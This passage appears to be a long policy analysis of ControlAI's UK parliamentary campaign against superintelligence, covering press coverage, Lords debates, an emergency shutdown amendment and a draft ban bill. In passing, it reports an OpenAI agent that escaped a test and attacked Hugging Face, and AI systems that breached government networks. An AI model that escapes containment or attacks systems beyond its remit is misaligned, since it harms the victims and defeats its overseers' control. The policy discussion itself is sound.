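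lgonza left out a campaign on ControlAI's own subject. In August 2025, the activist group PauseAI UK published a letter from 60 parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges on AI safety, because Google had released a model without details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK's members had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Browne and Kidron signed both this letter and ControlAI's statement. It is easier to criticise one company over one release than to endorse a statement about superintelligence, so the two are not equivalent. Still, the letter suggests that constituents' emails can win far more than the 5 to 10 signatures that lgonza attributes to them in ControlAI's case.

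ControlAI did well for three people working on a subject that most parliamentarians knew little about. Its pace was good rather than exceptional. lgonza acknowledges that the Big Ask and the People's Pledge contributed to major changes in the law or constitution, which ControlAI has not done so far.

### Press coverage

Perrigo's February 2025 article led with ControlAI's YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, whose results TIME had before anyone else. Only 9 per cent of respondents trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Perrigo later described the statement as a call for new laws on superintelligent AI. He quoted its second and third paragraphs but not the first, so his readers did not learn that the 16 signatories had signed a text about extinction.

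Perrigo contrasted Prime Minister Keir Starmer's promise that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation with Miotti's complaint that Labour was "sidelining their promises" for the sake of growth. Miotti asked for "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation" of the most powerful models. He added that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems until "we know how to prove that they're safe", which for now would amount to a ban. TIME gave the article a second title, "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI", which matched the poll, although the signatories had not asked for such a ban.

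The Guardian had the exclusive when the campaign passed 100 signatories. Its article of 8 December 2025, *Scores of UK parliamentarians join call to regulate most powerful AI systems*, presented the campaign as a demand for regulation, and the headline did not mention a ban. García Martínez recalls that several signatories gave strong public statements for the article. TechRepublic and MLex were among the outlets that followed within days, and their headlines did not mention a ban either. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) led with "binding controls" and concern that ministers were being too cautious. In *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation to prevent extinction risk*, Hersey (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the signatories wanted the government to bring forward the legislation it had promised.

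That week ControlAI called its signatories "the world's first such coalition to recognize the threat posed by AI", and Friedman repeated the claim. lgonza looked for earlier examples in the US, the EU, the UK and Canada, and found only one sitting legislator who had signed a public statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign. This was Ted Lieu, an American congressman who had signed the 2023 declaration. They say their search was not exhaustive. ControlAI's claim is plausible for extinction risk, but PauseAI UK had gathered 60 parliamentarians around a different AI safety concern three months earlier.

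Fortune published *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) on 30 July 2026, soon after OpenAI revealed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The article centres on an interview with Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and signatory, and also mentions that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed the campaign. Berger wanted superintelligence "formally recognized" as a security threat, "with guardrails put in place". But her first complaint was that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and her idea of success included "serious and significant investment" in British AI.

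Lord Browne, by contrast, argues in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition (Browne, 2026). Both peers can support the statement without contradicting themselves, but a journalist who interviewed only one of them would get a very different idea of the campaign's aims depending on which one it was.

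The coverage was mostly friendly. Neither Perrigo nor Ahmed quoted any criticism of the campaign or asked how much a signature commits a parliamentarian to, though commenters on online forums did ask. Miotti counts 18 media publications about superintelligence that resulted from ControlAI's work between December 2024 and January 2026. ControlAI supplied the poll behind the first major article, and the news in the second was ControlAI's own count of signatories, so the coverage is better evidence of its skill with the press than of independent interest in the campaign.

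In September 2026, TIME's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in Britain and the United States that would prohibit superintelligence. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) covered a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill. The 125 signatories of the earlier statement had not asked for a prohibition.

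## What followed in Parliament and in government policy

In the year after the campaign passed 100 signatories, parliamentarians debated superintelligence several times, and in September 2026 one of them introduced a bill to ban it. ControlAI helped with much of this. The government still has not introduced the binding regulation that Labour promised in 2024.

### Debates in December and January

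MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, two days after the Guardian reported the 100 signatories. Despite the timing, the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025) suggests that PauseAI, rather than ControlAI, was behind the debate. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened it, thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare and urged colleagues to read PauseAI's briefing. A Labour MP spotted ControlAI's staff in the public gallery.

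The debate took place in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on them. Most of the backbenchers talked about chatbots, deepfakes, jobs or copyright. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP and signatory, asked for a worldwide ban on superintelligence until people can understand and control it. Anneliese Dodds's request was closer to the statement she had signed. She wanted an AI bill that would make companies test their most advanced models in advance and be open about safety. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI "at the point of use", meaning that, for example, the medical regulator would handle AI in medicine and the financial regulator would handle AI in banking. He would not say whether an AI bill was coming.

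ControlAI's role is easier to see in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international prohibition. These are ControlAI's goals, and they go well beyond the statement. Baroness Ritchie mentioned "helpful briefings" from ControlAI. Baroness Foster told peers that AI systems are grown, not built, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's guess that people understand 3 per cent of how they work. García Martínez makes both points in her briefings. But Fairfax had first spoken in the Lords about AI in his twenties, and again two years before this debate, so he might well have raised the subject without ControlAI.

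Lord Leong, answering for the government, again argued for regulating AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this exempted the developers of general AI. Leong said ministers were still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data or models, and that he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill. That may be true, but Labour had promised only to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.

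On 26 January, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said people were still debating what it was and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament). Three days later, Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium, and he and Foster thanked ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

Several peers spoke for a moratorium, including the Bishop of Hereford, who called it the only safe way forward. Lord Tarassenko thought that nobody could enforce one, but he wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI and to consider a legal power to make companies open their models to the AI Security Institute, which tests them only by voluntary agreement. Although he rejected ControlAI's goal, his proposals were close to what the group asks for in its statement.

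Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She described the institute's work, including tests of more than 30 models and a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI under control, and finished by arguing that Britain would be safest as a global leader in developing and deploying AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, treated this as a dismissal, which seems fair. The following week, answering Baroness Berger, Leong said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security (Parallel Parliament (2026)). In just over a week, ministers had told the Lords both that superintelligence might be impossible and that it might be four years away. They proposed no law on either occasion.

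### An emergency shutdown power

ControlAI next tried to change the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting the computer networks behind essential services. As a government bill, it is far more likely to become law than a private member's bill. By May 2026 Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's backing, had proposed an amendment, NC12, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven other MPs supported it: Lake, Mohamed, seven Labour MPs and two Conservatives. The government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

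Ministers could use the power only if an AI system had helped to compromise a computer network and the result threatened a catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life or disruption of essential services. They would have to explain their decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would need shutdown equipment and would have to practise using it. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would also require reports every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Miotti had given Friedman almost the same definition of superintelligence in December.

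Miotti argued that the amendment would help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain. But the text does not seem to allow this, because it covers only AI systems that a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, can already use. Ministers could not use the power if a company lost control of a model during training, before releasing it, though this is one of the cases that worry ControlAI most.

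On 16 June the Commons considered NC12 alongside many other amendments, on subjects from supermarkets to Chinese-made components (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). It is unclear whether Sobel pressed it to a vote, and without government support it had little chance of passing. The bill then went to the Lords, where peers were proposing their own amendments in August (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)).

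### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. He told MPs that superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (Pinsent Masons). MPs often bring such bills to draw attention to a problem (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

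ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop such a system, or to intentionally deploy or operate one, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model's destruction.

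This definition spares a court from measuring intelligence, but it also covers systems that few people would call superintelligent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company gave to selected firms in April 2026, had reportedly found thousands of security flaws in software. If a criminal gang used a similar model to disable the computers of several police forces for a week, the police would have been "rendered ineffective". A prosecutor could then argue that the model met the definition, even if it were worse than an average person at many other tasks. The developer would answer that the gang had done the damage, but the definition does not require the AI to act alone. But a system that outdid every living mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to the state.

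Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI already in use has the traits the American bill would ban.

Proving that a system could defeat the army before it has tried would be difficult. ControlAI therefore also wants to control what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need on the way to superintelligence:

- **Computing power.** Large suppliers would have to record who their customers are, how much they use and, where known, what for. All suppliers would have to report suspected crimes.
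- **Dangerous skills.** The draft lists hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. The home secretary would set precautions that developers must take to avoid improving these skills, such as filtering the data they train on.
- **Automated AI research.** Pursuing this would be a crime in itself, with the same maximum sentence as building superintelligence.

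The rules on skills could greatly affect ordinary AI development. If a company's work leads to a model that is materially better at hacking, a court must presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. New general-purpose models tend to be better than old ones at programming, and therefore at hacking, so many releases could trigger this presumption. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had considered the risk and acted reasonably. The ban also applies to the state, so an intelligence agency that deliberately trained a model to break into foreign networks by itself would appear to be breaking the law.

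ControlAI's draft ban on automated research would apply, for example, to an engineer at an AI company in London who leaves a group of AI agents running overnight. The agents devise changes to the way a model learns, write the code, train 40 small models and choose which design to develop further, without anyone approving the steps in between. The engineer could go to prison for life. Her work would be legal if she approved each design before the agents tried it. Requiring approval is reasonable if the fear is that AI will improve itself in ways nobody has examined, but she could comply by approving all 40 designs without reading them.

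The ban also has no minimum model size, so it could cover a hospital researcher who uses the same agents to build a small model that finds tumours in scans. Her lawyer could point out that the draft targets the objective of "enabling" AI to do research, and that she was only using a tool somebody else had made. The home secretary could also exempt work like hers in regulations. Even so, ControlAI's bill should clearly permit her work, since the group, in its statement, praises specialised AI for advancing medicine.

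Some of the drafting needs correcting. For instance, the penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to the wrong subsection. Professional drafters would fix such errors in a bill with government support, and they could also narrow the research offence.

### The letter to the prime minister

Three days after Sobel's speech, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. Stan reported that the signers included 15 former ministers.

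At least three of the people Stan named had also signed the earlier statement: Lord Butler, John McDonnell and Baroness Foster. They had moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. In May, 93 of the statement's signatories sat at Westminster. Even if everyone who signed the letter came from that group, around 20 of the 93 did not sign it, and the number is higher if the letter attracted new people. Some of them may have missed the email. Support for a ban was probably much larger than sceptics of the vague statement would have expected, since well over half of the Westminster signatories may have been willing to go further.

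The government said that the bill was not the right approach, though it was "exploring future interventions", in the words of BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, which summarised the Guardian's report. Ministers had already given their reasons in Parliament. They prefer to regulate AI where people use it, they trust the AI Security Institute to warn them of dangers, and they want Britain to have its own AI industry.

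The bill's second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November. MPs very probably did not debate it that day. Most private members' bills come up only when a Friday sitting has run out of time, and a single MP can then block them by calling out "object". *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) also described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on this subject in the main Commons chamber, which could hardly be true if MPs had debated a ban there six days earlier. Lake was due to call for binding regulation and limits on what he called runaway machine intelligence. Backbenchers can secure such a debate without the government's agreement, but ministers do not have to act on it.

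### Whether Britain should ban it alone

Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives in the January moratorium debate, argued that a ban works only if the whole world follows it. He noted that North Korea obtained nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first while a ban restrained the West. Ben Spencer, another Conservative, had told MPs in December that it was naive at best to expect hostile states to respect international rules on AI.

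Al-Qaeda is a poor example because developers train the most advanced models in very large data centres full of specialised chips, which a terrorist group could not easily buy or conceal. Goldsmith made this point in the first Lords debate, noting that the chips depend on scarce machines and that governments could monitor them. China is a much harder case because it already has the money, the engineers and an AI industry.

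Markham's objection to a one-sided moratorium did not really address Hunt's proposal, which was for an international one, but it does apply to Sobel's bill. Under ControlAI's draft, the home secretary must seek a worldwide treaty and hold a meeting of ministers every six months, but the British ban takes effect three months after the bill becomes law, even if no other country has agreed to anything. The ban would cover only work done in the UK, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could respond by moving researchers to California.

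Supporters reply that somebody has to go first. Hunt and the Conservative Baroness Harding both cited the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos alive for more than 14 days. At the time, nobody could do so for more than about two days. Britain settled the moral question early, other countries copied its rules, and British research benefited. This is a good argument for writing rules before a technology exists, but a weaker one for acting alone, because an embryo experiment abroad could not endanger anybody in Britain, while a superintelligent system built abroad could.

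Supporters also point to treaties that countries signed in difficult times. Hunt mentioned the nuclear agreement of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones said that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, within two years, but it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. Companies could also replace the banned chemicals with others, whereas a company that gives up superintelligence has no equivalent product to sell. The treaties show that rivals can agree to limit something dangerous, but not that they would do so quickly enough in the case of superintelligence. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative who found a moratorium "highly desirable", did not think it possible in the short term because the United States would stand in the way while Donald Trump was president.

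The government's alternative, regulating AI at the point of use, also has a gap, because it does nothing about a system that becomes dangerous before anyone has used it. Clement-Jones argued in the Lords that once a system is more intelligent than its regulator, nobody can regulate how it is used. This objection supports legal duties on developers, such as compulsory testing, as much as it supports a ban.

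### What happened to the promised AI bill

Ministers were already backing away from the promise by the time the campaign passed 100 signatories. In early December 2025 the technology secretary gave evidence to the Commons science and technology committee. Spencer took her to mean that there would be no general AI law before the next election. Dame Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, gave a milder account, saying that the technology secretary would legislate where she saw a need but would not commit to an AI bill. In late January, Clement-Jones complained that the government had published neither a draft nor a consultation in the 18 months since its promise.

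By July 2026 the government was bringing forward a different bill. Asked in the Lords when AI regulation would come, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", intended to make regulation help the economy benefit from AI (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). When a peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory AI standards, the minister talked about investment, data centres and training for workers. She also said the government would act if it found gaps in the law.

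The number of signatories rose from 16 to 125, while the policy they had asked for became less likely. ControlAI did not cause this, and the government might have dropped the subject sooner without the campaign, but there is no sign so far that the signatures changed any law. ControlAI did have a direct effect inside Parliament, where it wrote Sobel's bill, supported his amendment and helped peers prepare for debates, which four of them acknowledged on the record.

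Ministers also had reasons not to legislate. They wanted economic growth, and Leong told the Lords that Britain depends mainly on American companies for the most capable models. The government had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to secure access to theirs. A law that those companies disliked could have put that access at risk, and might also have annoyed the Trump administration. The companies had plenty of opportunities to tell ministers this, since lgonza counted 530 or more meetings with ministers in the months when the promised bill faded. The count doesn't show what anyone asked for, and many of the meetings may have been about data centres or public contracts, but it suggests that ministers heard the industry's views far more often than ControlAI's.

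Interest in a ban had grown by September 2026, partly for reasons outside the campaign. One was the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic employee had also put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent, and BriefTea presents the letter to Burnham as following such warnings. In November, Lake cited AI systems that had breached government networks and an engineer who had left Anthropic. ControlAI was ready with a finished bill, an MP willing to introduce it and a long list of colleagues to ask for support. The 70 who signed would probably have had no bill to support without ControlAI, though fewer might have signed if the incidents had not happened.

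Burnham has since said that the UK is "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI. The letter's signers had asked him for this kind of leadership, but Davies links the remark to the warnings about AI and does not mention the letter. Such cooperation could also take the form of an agreement on testing or sharing information that lets companies keep building superintelligence.
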